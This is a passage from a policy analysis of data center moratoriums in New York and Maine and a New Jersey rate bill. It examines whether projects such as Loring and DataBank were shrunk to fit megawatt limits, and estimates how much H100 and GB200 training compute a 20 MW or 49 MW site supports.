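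On December 2, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that the bill was on its way to Hochul's desk. Because the legislature has adjourned, the bill will not become law unless Hochul signs it within 30 days of receiving it. State officials must hold a technical conference on grid connections by December 31 and publish a white paper by February 12, 2027, but neither step ends the pause.

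A New Jersey bill on electricity rates would combine data centers far more broadly than any of these pauses. As Utility Dive quotes it, regulators would add together the demand of data centers that have a common owner, are on the same or contiguous sites, "or share substantial physical, operational, or interconnection infrastructure." Because of the "or," the bill, read literally, would combine all of a company's data centers in the state, however far apart they are. Overcounting does less harm in a rate bill than in a construction ban, since the owner pays a different price for electricity but can still build.

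### Small projects and projects cut to fit

The developer of a data center just below a limit may never have wanted a bigger one, so size alone does not prove avoidance. Showing that a developer cut a project to fit requires evidence of an earlier, larger plan and of a reduction made in response to the limit.

Maine's best-documented example is a data center that LiquidCool Solutions planned in a warehouse at the former Loring Air Force Base. Sachs told IT Brew that the project was "able to move forward within the 20-mw limit," although The County's *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring* reports that the company had an agreement for 24 MW from the local utility in addition to 2 MW already available in the building. The company's vice chair, Herb Zien, had earlier spoken of expanding to as much as 50 MW.

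Asked about the bill, Zien said, "We can live with that, I think." To stay below 20 MW, the company would have had to give up about a quarter of the 26 MW it had arranged, or 60% of the larger plan. Governing's *A First-of-Its-Kind State Ban Targets Energy-Hungry Data Centers* listed Loring among the projects that the bill would obstruct. That listing is consistent with Sachs's account, because the company could have opened a smaller data center but could not have expanded it before late 2027.

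The Loring project had therefore not always been small, but it is only partial evidence of a project being cut to fit the limit. Zien was willing to accept the limit and said it had become an issue in arranging finance. There is no report that the company changed its design, and the veto removed the need to.

DataBank's expansion in Orangetown, New York, appears to have been below the limit anyway. The Rockland County Business Journal quotes the company's lawyer as saying that the second phase is 15 MW and that "even with both phases, we are still under the 50 MW threshold." The article doesn't suggest that DataBank had reduced the project because of the order.

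The unsigned bill could block DataBank's second phase if the first uses at least 5 MW, because the two together would then reach 20 MW. The second phase would avoid this if it counted as a permit modification. Foley & Lardner warns developers generally that a project designed for the 50 MW limit could later face a 20 MW limit. A cautious developer might therefore aim for 19 MW now, even though the only limit in force is 50 MW.

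Most of New York's proposed data centers are so large that shrinking them to get under a megawatt limit would be unattractive. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 large data centers waiting for grid connections, with a combined load of 9,682 MW, or about 346 MW each on average. To fall below 50 MW, an average project would have to shrink by 86% or be divided among seven sites that don't touch. Low-communication training makes it easier to use such sites together, but each would need its own land, buildings and grid connection. The limits are more likely to affect the size of projects that were already fairly close to them.

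### How much computing fits in 20 MW

Megawatts are a convenient stand-in for computing power because utilities already measure them and a large load is hard to hide. But each generation of chips does more computing per megawatt.

By the figures used earlier, an H100 needs about 1.25 kW, including its share of the server but not cooling. If cooling and other losses add a quarter, it needs about 1.56 kW:

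20,000 kW ÷ 1.56 kW ≈ 12,800 H100s

The same 20 MW can power and cool about 100 racks of GB200 chips, which came out roughly two years later.

| Chips | Number in 20 MW | Maximum 16-bit speed | Time to perform 10^26 operations at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 12,800 | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s | about 7.5 months |
| GB200 | 7,200 | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s | a little over 5 months |

The newer chips give the owner about 40% more computing from the same electricity, but this estimate depends on how much cooling and other losses are assumed to add to the H100's power use. The gain is about 25% if they add a tenth and about 70% if they add half.

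Better algorithms make a bigger difference than newer chips. At the lowest rate Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, or ninefold in two years. Together with the newer chips, this would make a 20 MW data center about 13 times as effective for training after two years, with no change in its electricity use.

Hochul's higher limit allows very large training runs. The order would not delay construction of a 49 MW data center, which, if filled with GB200 racks, could perform 10^26 operations in about 66 days, enough to reach the threshold in New York's RAISE Act.

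The pause could still hold back a lot of computing, because many of the proposed projects are above 50 MW. According to Foley & Lardner, requests for nearly 12,000 MW of data center load were waiting for grid connections in May 2026. If developers built all of that capacity and filled it with GB200 racks, it would support almost 11 million H100-equivalents. The effect is certainly smaller, since some of these data centers would do other work and others will never be built.

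A state that wanted to hold computing power constant would have to lower its megawatt limit as chips improved. In this example, the limit would have to fall from 20 MW to about 14 MW after one chip generation. Maine and New York had no reason to include such a reduction in their measures, because a 20 MW data center puts the same load on the grid whichever chips it contains.
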